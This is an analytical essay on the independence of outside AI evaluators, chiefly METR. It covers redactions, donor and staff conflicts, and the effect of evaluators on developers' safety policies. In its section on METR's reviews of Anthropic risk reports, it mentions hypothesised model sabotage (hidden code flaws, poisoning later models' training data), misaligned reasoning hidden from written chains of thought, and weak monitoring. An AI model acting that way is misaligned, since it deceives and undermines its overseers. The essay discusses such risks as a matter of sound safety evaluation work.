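METR said that its reliance on strong working relationships with companies affected the project's design, including the silent exit, as well as smaller decisions. It also set "a relatively high bar" for objecting to redactions, and in some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main question.

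A careful author would leave out a claim like that about anyone. The omission would suggest softening if METR held favourable claims to a lower standard. The people who decided what was relevant also needed the companies' goodwill. METR stood by its conclusions, and nothing in its account suggests that it hid a serious danger.

METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which seems a bigger loss. A government deciding where to look first or a customer choosing a supplier would want to know which company monitored its agents worst. A company with poor monitoring also has less reason to improve if METR describes only the industry as a whole.

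Readers could easily miss how much the companies had removed. METR states at the start of the report that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. But METR admitted that companies had removed several interesting details that supported its key claims, without any note in the text. METR had been more specific about its evaluation of GPT-5 the year before. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed the redactions, which included details of a checklist that METR used, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato said none of them affected the conclusions. Such a list is little burden for a developer and gives readers some idea of what is missing.

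One reader of METR's summary commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That was probably true in February 2026, but it became less true in September, when Amodei and Altman publicly promised to give evaluators access. A company that loses its evaluators now also breaks a promise, so METR is in a stronger position to ask for more than it did in the pilot.

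### Five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic became harsher as the two organisations worked together more. If METR were protecting its access, the reviews should have stayed mild or become milder.

| Date of review | Anthropic's subject | METR's view of the argument | METR's view of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Mostly adequate, with three significant issues | Low |
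| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Several weak claims | Very low but not negligible |
| May 2026 | Automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models | Does not adequately support its conclusion | Very low |
| October 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment | Probably low |
| November 2026 | Automated research by the models of July 2026 | Models may already have crossed a warning threshold | Low |

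The first was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had considered nine ways its models might contribute to a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes, such as inserting hidden flaws in code or poisoning the training data of later models. METR agreed that all nine contributed little risk. Its main disagreement was that Claude Opus 4 might have misaligned "instincts" that never appeared in its written reasoning, though METR considered this unlikely and did not think it created significant risk.

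METR counted 6 significant and 17 minor issues in an earlier version of this review, and 3 significant and 9 minor issues in the final version. At least 11 issues therefore disappeared, and probably more, because some of those in the final version were new. METR said Anthropic's published report had addressed many of its points. A review should lead to such fixes, but readers of the final version cannot tell which issues Anthropic fixed and which it persuaded METR to drop.

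METR handled this better in March 2026, when it published one review of the version of Anthropic's report it first received and another of a revised version, with an appendix on the differences between the two. It recommended that people read the first. METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but it had noticed some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed, and it suspected there was more. It was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

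The May review was much more critical. Anthropic had argued, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found problems with the survey's sample size, framing and choice of answers, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model.

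However, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic relied substantially on unpublished evidence, and that METR did not consider whether Anthropic was right to withhold it. In October 2025, Anthropic had asked METR to judge its redactions, and METR found them justified. This time Anthropic did not request comment on any specific redactions. A developer can therefore limit criticism by not requesting comment, even if it never edits the review.

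The October 2026 review is the best evidence that METR does not soften its findings. Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. They wrote this while Anthropic could still have vetoed the review.

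METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

METR has been willing to tell Anthropic that its arguments are poor, but it accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion in all five reviews. This agreement is not evidence of bias, because an honest reviewer would also have agreed if the risk was low each time. However, METR has not yet had to publish the finding most likely to make it lose access, which is that a model is too dangerous to keep using.

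The trend toward harsher reviews is also weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic's models became much more capable between the first review and the last, so Anthropic had more to prove when arguing that they were safe. METR could have been slightly too gentle throughout and still have become harsher because the arguments got worse relative to the danger.

### How much faster Anthropic is working

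METR's November assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research was a test of what evaluators can publish with much better access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for just over eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

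*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of the access Anthropic gave it as "unprecedented". Anthropic shared forecasts of how a future model would perform, but it could decline individual requests. Brinsa points out that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. METR therefore analysed Anthropic's measurements of those models instead of making its own.

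The main published measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025.

This estimate is much less certain than it sounds. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but that covers only errors in the models' scores. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

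METR also used evidence that it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear instructions, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

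It is hard to say whether this conclusion was soft or harsh. A high figure could alarm regulators, but it also supports Amodei's case for slowing the whole industry, and could impress investors. Anthropic discussed the subject in its S-1, the filing American companies make before selling shares to the public, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Either strong evidence changed their minds or Anthropic's researchers were persuasive, and readers can't see enough of the evidence to tell which.

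### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's correction of Anthropic's figure is easier to interpret. Anthropic had told the public in August that it had not yet reached a factor of 2, and METR's figure was just under that, at 1.97.

A difference of 0.03 would normally be insignificant, and no available method could measure it, but Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a threshold. According to Cotra, Anthropic reaches the threshold when its models are improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. By saying "not yet", Anthropic was telling the public that it had not reached the threshold.

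Anthropic had some basis for its wording. In the private version of its August risk report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Brinsa reports that Anthropic then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." The public needed that sentence more than the estimate, because without it a reader would think Anthropic was confident that it had not reached the threshold, when it was unsure.

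By November, Anthropic was telling potential investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought it already had, based on METR's assessment and the policy's text.

METR published an embarrassing comparison between what Anthropic had told the public and what it had written privately. Nobody would have known about the difference if METR had read only the public version. This counts strongly against the idea that METR protects the company that gives it access. Anthropic deserves some credit for not redacting the comparison.

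### What a reader can check

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, responded to the developers' September promises of access with *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), which considers how to make the results of that access useful. The title's distinction between access and evidence applies well to the November assessment. Anthropic had said evaluators would share evidence as well as conclusions, but it redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

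| METR's finding | What a reader can check | What a reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores are rising about 1.9 times as fast | Results for released models, and how the estimate varies with the method | Anthropic's scores for models that METR did not try |
| Models are improving about twice as fast overall | Whether this is consistent with the benchmark estimates | METR's reading of the redacted evidence |
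| AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration | Very little | METR's reasons, which Anthropic redacted |
| Nothing METR observed would stop further acceleration | Very little | The analysis of possible bottlenecks, which Anthropic redacted |

The findings at the bottom of the table matter most for the future. If AI caused the acceleration and nothing is about to stop it, each generation of models could help build the next one even faster. But if the cause was a run of good ideas from human researchers, progress might soon return to its old pace. Although Cotra works for METR, she did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, so she had to take these findings on trust.

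Readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. Another honest team with the same documents might have arrived at 1.5. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions as protecting commercially sensitive details but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check.

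Much of the public will see only the conclusion. AP (2026), for example, reported that Anthropic was developing AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago" and credited an independent monitoring group. Because most people will never check such a finding, at least a few experts need to be able to check it.

### How far public evidence goes

Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, tried to answer a related question using only public information. Anthropic had said that its staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had from 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, applied several standard economic models, and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagreed. Anyone who doubts the assumptions can change them and repeat the calculation.

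Doubling researchers' output less than doubles the pace of progress, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and computing power matter equally, so the speed of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. If AI doubles researchers' output and computing power stays the same, discoveries come about 1.4 times as fast (√2).

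Cotra estimates that discoveries would have to come two to three times as fast for models to improve twice as fast as before. In this model, researchers would need to produce four to nine times as much (2² to 3²). She thinks the true figure may now be about ten, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

Kwa's conclusion that output has more than doubled is therefore compatible with METR's overall estimate, but also with a much smaller acceleration. Anthropic's staff told METR in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. That was wise, because the programmers in its 2025 trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

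Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at the old rate. That argument no longer worked once METR added scores for Anthropic's unreleased models. In this case, access produced new public evidence, even though Anthropic withheld much of the rest.

### Reports that nobody sees

The published record is also incomplete in a way that careful reading cannot fix, because it contains only the reports that evaluators began, finished and released. A developer may invite reviews only when it expects good results, withdraw from an assessment halfway through, or persuade the evaluator to drop a criticism from the draft. Each of these makes the published reports more favorable than a complete record would be.

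Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that evaluators begin 40 assessments, 10 of which would end in unfavourable reports. Developers stop six of those 10, and also stop three of the 30 favourable ones for ordinary reasons such as a cancelled model. Every published report is honest, but only four of the 31 (13%) are unfavourable, compared with 25% if all 40 had been published.

There are so few reports that a single missing one matters. Anthropic deserves credit for not vetoing the October 2026 review, but we cannot learn from that decision what happens when a company does use its veto, because nobody outside would read the result. METR's published criticism is therefore evidence mainly about the companies that tolerate criticism. Donors should be careful not to conclude that Anthropic's safety arguments are worse than those of a competitor that has never asked for a review.

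We can't tell from the record how common softening is. METR admitted that some occurred in early 2026, and its reviews of Anthropic show that it was limited in at least those cases. We also don't know how many assessments developers have refused or abandoned.

### Records that would reveal the gaps

A public register would expose most abandoned assessments, though a company could still withdraw from one without giving a reason. The evaluator and developer would register each assessment when they agreed on it, before either knew the result, and would list its subject and a date for the report. Medical researchers have a similar problem with trials that disappoint their sponsors, and many journals now refuse to publish a trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling the first patient.

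METR offered the silent exit because it wanted to keep good relations with the companies, and some of them might have refused to join without it. A register could also deter companies from joining, though that risk is smaller now that OpenAI and Anthropic have both made public commitments. METR tentatively plans to repeat the *Frontier Risk Report* in late 2026, and has said future assessments should have clearer standards for what developers disclose. It could begin the next one by announcing which companies have agreed to take part.

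A register would not include assessments that a developer refused at the start. Evaluators could publish a yearly list of the companies they approached, the subjects they asked to study, and the answers they received. An evaluator that fears offending a company could give its figures to an industry body, which would publish only the totals. Donors would read 12 reports differently if they knew that developers had refused 40 other proposals.

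Criticisms removed during drafting are harder to trace. An evaluator could give its first complete draft to another evaluator bound by the same confidentiality rules, who would compare it with the published version and report how many criticisms were removed and why. METR already does part of this in its paired reviews of Anthropic's reports. A reviewer could also check whether weak but flattering claims were kept while weak but unflattering ones were cut.

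None of these records would show a criticism that an evaluator decided not to write down. Someone would have to ask the evaluators, and could do so through an anonymous survey of current and former staff at METR, Apollo and similar organisations. The questions could cover whether they had ever dropped a finding to protect a relationship, how serious the finding was, and whether the developer had asked them to drop it. The survey would cost a funder very little and would not need any developer's permission.

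## Whether donations make an evaluator independent

METR takes no money from developers, so no developer can cut its income after a harsh report. METR could still have reasons to go easy on a company. It uses developers' models for free, some of its staff are close to people whose work they judge, and much of the philanthropic money in its field comes from people who have invested in Anthropic.

### Free use of models

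Developers charge for their models by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. METR says it uses "significant free tokens" from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon for its evaluations, research and engineering. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* had already mentioned computing credits from developers in 2024.

Gyges objected that tokens are worth cash because they are the main product AI companies sell. Gyges thought METR could resell its tokens for many millions of dollars, but was sure it never would. METR's account of its funding doesn't give the tokens' dollar value, so donors cannot compare them with the rest of its income.

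Some of this support is unavoidable. METR can't test Claude without using Claude, and if it paid the normal price, donors' money would go to the company under test. Free tokens for everyday programming are harder to justify, because they save METR money on work unrelated to testing the company that supplied them. After its recent fundraising, METR could probably afford to buy them.

AVERI, an AI auditing institute led by Miles Brundage, has made the same compromise. It refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives but accepts free use of models from six companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

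METR could replace free tokens with paid ones, but it could not replace the workspace and internal tools it uses at Anthropic. Any embedded evaluator depends on its host in this way. Anthropic's test bars operational dependence, so a strict reading of it would rule out all embedded evaluators.

### Gifts from developers' employees

METR's ban on gifts from employees of frontier companies also covers donations made at their direction. METR was still open to such gifts, within limits, at the time of Barnes's appeal, so the ban came later, but METR doesn't say when.

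The new rule could cost METR a lot of money, because METR is giving up donations from people who own Anthropic shares just as this money becomes available. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes a coming wave of these donations, and AI safety groups are likely to receive some of it.

An evaluator has a good reason to refuse donations from an AI company's employees. Suppose it receives $3.2 million of its $10 million income from Anthropic employees, about the same proportion as Transluce did in 2025. If a damning report halved the value of their stock and they gave half as much the next year, the evaluator would lose $1.6 million, even if none of them resented the report. The evaluator could foresee such a loss before publishing.

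METR's rule does not completely remove the problem, because METR accepts money from pooled funds, including those of Longview and the German organisation Effektiv Spenden. An Anthropic employee could give to a pooled fund and let its managers choose the recipients. The employee would then not have directed any money to METR, even if some of it went there. The managers would protect METR from an angry donor, but a fall in Anthropic's value could still reduce METR's funding.

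This kind of dependence has hurt charities before. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, grants from its Future Fund were clawed back. Transformer reports the view that nobody could reclaim gifts from legitimately earned Anthropic shares in this way, even if the whole AI industry collapsed. New gifts would still stop after such a collapse.

### Donors who own part of a developer

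The largest known holding belongs to charities linked to Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The couple launched the foundation Good Ventures in 2011 to give away Moskovitz's Facebook fortune. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, began as a way to distribute the foundation's money. In 2025 the couple moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle, according to Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*.

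Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic, claimed in a post on X that Good Ventures holds this stake, that it had grown to more than $7.7 billion by September 2026, and that it makes up most of the foundation's portfolio. These claims are unconfirmed. Bass concluded that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll", but this would not follow even if the figures were right, because Anthropic does not decide how its shareholders spend their money and METR is free to raise money elsewhere.

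The stake could still give a donor a strong interest in Anthropic's success. If Bass's figure is right and a harsh report lowered Anthropic's value by 1%, Good Ventures would lose $77 million, more than METR raised in its recent six-month drive. Even if 1% of that money would otherwise have gone to METR, METR would lose only $770,000. So the donor has far more reason than the evaluator to want a mild report, and the danger depends on how much influence the donor has over the evaluator.

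By that measure, the critics have focused on the wrong organisation. METR has many donors, and its list of main supporters does not include Coefficient Giving. But most of the documented donations to Apollo came from Moskovitz or Open Philanthropy, and Epoch AI's share is even higher. Epoch's *Funders* gives amounts for roughly $50 million in donations, of which about $47.8 million, or 96%, came from Coefficient Giving. Epoch also earns money from contracts, and Apollo now has investors and clients, so neither gets all its income from this donor. Still, losing Coefficient Giving's support would be much harder for either of them than for METR.

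An evaluator that wants donors without financial ties to AI developers has few to choose from. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. People who worried early about AI often put money into both safety research and the developer that seemed most careful.

Moskovitz and Tuna's transfer reduces the conflict, because money in a charitable vehicle can no longer make them richer. Bak-Coleman (2026) anticipated this defense in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* and replied that the problem is the structure rather than anyone's intentions. He asked how people would feel if charities with similar ties to BP and Shell funded the groups that evaluated those companies. Most people would probably trust those groups less. Their reports might still be accurate, but an evaluator the public distrusts can't do much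 to settle an argument about safety.

According to Bak-Coleman, the AEF-1 standard allows an evaluator's donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, so readers may not know about them. Evaluators could fix this by asking every major donor about its holdings and publishing the answers. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists funding among the subjects covered by its confidentiality levels. Donors may have good reasons for privacy, but an evaluator should not accept a large anonymous gift from someone with a large stake in a developer.

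### The money that came through RAND

According to Gyges, METR also received Coefficient Giving's money indirectly, because its recent funding included $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* reproduces a record of the original grant. In September 2025, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $10 million over three years for Canary, RAND's joint project with METR. The record does not show that any of this money reached METR.

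Gyges called the arrangement something like "a shell game", and guessed that the terms left few possible recipients and that RAND probably received the money on the unspoken understanding that METR would get it. Gyges admitted having no proof. The matching sums fit this theory, but an open grant to Canary is a simpler explanation. METR had announced its part in the project in 2024, so a funder could expect METR to benefit without any secret agreement.

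If the $10 million reached METR and was part of the roughly $71 million it reported in August, it made up about 14% of that total, slightly below the 15% benchmark for an auditor's income from one client. Losing the money would hurt METR, but it could survive. METR should still name Coefficient Giving as the original source, because a reader who saw only RAND's name would not learn of the link to Anthropic's shares.

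Gyges also argued that the original source of the money matters because of personal ties. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Several prominent METR employees also used to hold senior posts at Coefficient Giving. These links make it easier to imagine an informal understanding but are not evidence that one existed. Curi reported that METR told its critics it takes no funding from frontier developers, but this does not answer the objection about donors' shares.

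### Donors who expect bad news

Donors' beliefs can also put pressure on an evaluator. Much of the money comes from people connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated advanced AI as a possible threat to humanity. An evaluator that kept finding little danger might persuade these donors to fund something else.

A reward for alarm about AI would push findings in the opposite direction from a donor's shares. Bass argued both that METR can't risk harming Anthropic and that the same money rewards alarm. A theory that predicts both leniency and alarm is very hard to test, because almost any report would fit it.

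Little in METR's record supports the charge that it is alarmist. Its 2025 trial with programmers made AI look less powerful than many people expected, and in every review it has accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low. But METR's donors pay it to study loss of control, and different donors might have paid for more research on fraud or faulty medical advice. This doesn't make METR's findings wrong, but the public should not expect a few evaluators with similar donors to cover every important risk.

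### Friends, relatives and future employers

In a passage that Gyges quoted, METR disclosed that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. It also worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges compared this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated someone at the audited company would normally have to step aside. Gyges inferred that METR as a whole would probably have to withdraw under the same rules.

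That goes too far, since a few employees' friendships need not disqualify everyone. Gyges more usefully suggested that METR should hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public. The firm could ask about relationships that METR can't reasonably publish and, without naming anyone, report how many would break an accountant's rules.

The most serious publicly known family tie involved METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Christiano also founded the organisation where METR began. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

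If so, the investigator was not judging a company that her husband helped to oversee. METR did not say in its answer when OpenAI and Christiano began to discuss the seat. That also matters, because a likely appointment can influence someone almost as much as a current one. Nothing suggests that the marriage changed the findings. But METR now has another project at OpenAI, and the investigator should stay out of it while Christiano is on the board.

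Moves between employers are much more common. Tom Cunningham, the economist who left OpenAI for METR, then worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. Bak-Coleman found that the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention Cunningham's recent employment at OpenAI. Bak-Coleman also found that a researcher who had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to its GPT-4o safety report later co-wrote a Transluce study evaluating the same model.

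An evaluator who recently left an AI company knows where its records are and which of its claims deserve suspicion. They may also feel loyal to former colleagues, or resent them, so the direction of any bias is hard to guess. The bias from owning shares is easier to predict, because a former OpenAI employee who still owns shares gains when the company does well. A disclosure that gives the evaluator's departure date but not their remaining shares omits the more important fact.

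A possible future employer has more power over an evaluator than a past employer does, because it can still reward a favourable report. Anthropic had this power over the evaluator who was discussing a job there during the November assessment. METR disclosed the talks, but Anthropic's redactions prevented readers from checking whether the conflict had affected the result.

AI companies and safety officials told Curi that their research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the developers are well suited to evaluating models. This is a good reason to hire them, but a weaker one for letting them judge a former or future employer. If ten of METR's 35 or so staff had a disqualifying tie to Anthropic, METR would still have about 25 others to choose from, although some might lack the right skills.

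The small field also makes it harder for evaluators to check each other. For example, one METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce. The chief executive of Guidelight, another member of the AI Evaluator Forum, used to work at both OpenAI and Longview, which has funded METR. If donors pay one of these evaluators to repeat another's work, the second team may be too friendly to the first. A university or government team with fewer ties would be a better choice, even if it needed longer to learn the methods.

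### What the published policies allow

Apollo's approach to payment is almost the opposite of METR's. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, so Apollo generally asks its clients for the market rate. A developer that pays a normal fee is at least not doing Apollo a favour, whereas the free tokens METR receives have no agreed price.

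| Organisation | Payment from developers | Other support | Staff conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses it | Accepts free model use; refuses gifts from frontier companies' employees | Removes them where possible and discloses the rest |
| Apollo Research | Generally asks for the market rate, never tied to results | Refuses other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate | Takes anyone with a financial interest in the company off that evaluation |
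| Transluce | Allows it for evaluations, with disclosure | Accepts gifts from Anthropic and OpenAI employees, 38% of its revenue in 2025 | Unclear |
| Epoch AI | Aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants | Relies mainly on Coefficient Giving; also invests in AI stocks | Unclear |

Apollo Research has the clearest rule on staff's financial interests, because no one has to judge whether an interest is large enough to matter. Its rule on funding is less complete, because it bars extra grants and investments from the companies Apollo evaluates but not sales of a monitoring product to them. Apollo published the policy two months before announcing that it was becoming a company, and it should now state how much a developer may buy before Apollo stops evaluating that developer.

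Epoch AI works with the widest range of companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. It promises to disclose industry sponsorship and agreements that give companies access to its data, and before taking on a project it considers whether it will have full editorial independence. It has also worked for METR on a software engineering benchmark.

Epoch invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, within a diversified portfolio, so that it will have more money if AI becomes very important. No other item in the four policies is as odd. The investments make sense as a hedge, and the same argument could defend Good Ventures' stake in Anthropic. But Epoch publishes research on how fast AI is advancing, and its investments could gain value if investors believe that progress is fast. A fund that tracked the whole stock market would remove most of this conflict, but it would be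 a weaker hedge.

### When disclosure is not enough

Bak-Coleman quoted the test in METR's policy for staff conflicts. METR writes down the full details of each conflict and how the person contributed, then asks whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". This is a good question, but METR's staff are poor judges of it because they know and like the people involved. A few outsiders with no ties to AI companies could answer it instead.

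Disclosure is enough when readers can judge how much a tie matters. If METR published the value of the free tokens it gets from each company, anyone could compare that value with METR's budget. Disclosure is also enough for a job that someone left several years ago, provided the person has sold any shares in that employer.

Evaluators should recuse themselves if they own shares in the company, have a close relative in its leadership or are discussing a job there, because readers can't tell how far such a tie influenced a judgement, particularly when the evidence is secret. Recused evaluators can still share what they know. Bak-Coleman describes a rule that American heart specialists use when writing medical guidelines. A panel member with a relevant tie to a company may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations it affects. Similarly, an evaluator considering a job at Anthropic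 could explain its systems to colleagues but have no say in the final estimate.

Recusal can't solve a problem with a major donor, because the whole organisation depends on the money. Only other donors can reduce that dependence, and they can do so gradually. If an evaluator receives $8 million of its $10 million budget from one donor, another $6 million from new donors would cut that donor's share from 80% to 50%. If the evaluator also saved enough of the new money to cover a year's costs, it could publish a report that its main donor disliked and have time to find other funding if that donor withdrew.

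Friendships are harder to avoid. Evaluators need people who understand how developers train their models, and most of those people have worked together or will in the future. Recusing everyone with a friend at Anthropic might leave nobody able to do the work. METR could move out of an office it shares with developers' staff, but it would lose some informal contact that helps it learn what is happening inside the companies. Over time, evaluators could hire more people from fields such as accident investigation and financial auditing, who would need training in AI but would have fewer friends at the developers.

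## Whether outside evaluation changes what developers do

An evaluator with no conflicts of interest still achieves little if developers ignore its findings. The earlier illustration used an invented 25% chance that a finding changes a decision, and too few cases are documented to replace it with a real figure. METR told donors about the findings, software and research it produced between March and June 2026, but did not name any change that a developer had made as a result.

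Developers often adopt evaluators' methods, and evaluators have taught the public a good deal about how AI agents behave. There is much less evidence that evaluators have changed a developer's decision to train or release a model. It is also hard to tell which changes evaluators caused, because a company may thank an evaluator for a change it had already planned, or act on an evaluator's advice without saying so.

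### Safety policies built on METR's proposal

In 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed that developers commit to strengthening their safeguards as their models became more capable. It called a set of these if-then commitments a responsible scaling policy. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) gives the example of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Before building such a model, the developer would need security good enough to prevent its theft. Before releasing it, the developer would also need controls that stopped users from getting that help. A good policy would also state whether the developer would pause if it could not provide these protections.

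There is direct evidence that METR's proposal influenced Anthropic. Anthropic published its first policy a week before METR published the proposal, but METR had already been consulting several parties about the idea. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes its commitments as being in the spirit of the framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were developing. In its announcement, Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the framework that "inspired our approach" and called ARC Evals' expertise instrumental in designing Anthropic's evaluations.

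Anthropic's policy set out AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological materials, with stricter requirements at each higher level. The policy has affected at least one release. In May 2025, Anthropic said in its system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's tests, that it was applying the stricter third level because it could not rule out that the model needed it. An outside evaluator had helped to invent this kind of policy, but Anthropic made the decision itself.

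The evidence is weaker for other developers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with such policies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. But at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies had promised to write these policies, and four more made the same promise later. Some companies may have been following METR's idea, and others Anthropic's example or the wishes of governments.

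Anthropic dropped the most demanding commitment in its policy. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, says Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. In February 2026 Anthropic released a rewritten policy, saying it had learned about the benefits and shortcomings of the old one (Anthropic, 2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the pledge to pause was removed. One executive said it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

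METR foresaw this problem in 2023. Its proposal allowed a developer to continue if competitors' progress was dangerous enough, but only after trying everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would also have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them to replace regulation. A donor who funded this work in 2023 helped create a standard industry practice, but that practice could not make a company stop.

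### The review of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in 2025, is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and train it further. OpenAI could not take it back if criminals trained it to help with biological weapons or hacking. Before the release, OpenAI therefore trained some copies to be as dangerous as possible and tested them. It asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods.

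METR reports that it made 17 recommendations to OpenAI and marked six as urgent (METR, 2025). OpenAI had asked only for changes it could make within 14 business days, and METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the model.

Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had already beaten experts on the other three biology tests, so the ProtocolQA result could determine whether OpenAI classed a model as having "High" capability, the level at which it requires stronger safeguards. After the review, OpenAI fixed a version of the test that had overstated performance. It also gave the model extra training on procedures with deliberate errors and added a similar test that the model could not have seen before. The model still fell short of OpenAI's expert benchmarks on both tests, so the review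 strengthened the evidence for OpenAI's conclusion but did not change it.

OpenAI said it had acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all the reviewers, including nine of the 12 urgent ones. It counted nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, but METR's own figures add up to eight.

| Subject of METR's recommendation | Made | Adopted, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing out the model's full ability | 7 | 5 |
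| Extra tests | 6 | 2 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |

OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations and gave its reasons. Those recommendations probably came from the other reviewers, since METR thought OpenAI had at least partly addressed all of METR's urgent ones.

- **Better supporting software in every test.** A reviewer wanted OpenAI to let the model make several attempts at each task and keep the best. OpenAI had tried this in some tests and expected little gain from repeating the rest.
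- **Dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria for High capability.** A reviewer thought the test covered real laboratory work too imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because it provided information that no other test did.
- **Comparing the open model with closed ones that refuse dangerous requests.** OpenAI said its closed models hardly ever refused the harmless substitute tasks in its tests, so the comparison would reveal little.

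These are reasonable explanations, and OpenAI accepted a lot of advice about how to measure the danger. Its response to METR's urgent request for clear criteria for High capability was less satisfactory. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for biological and chemical risk before testing, but would not share them or explain why it chose them. Outsiders therefore can't tell how close the model came to the thresholds, or whether OpenAI applied them consistently.

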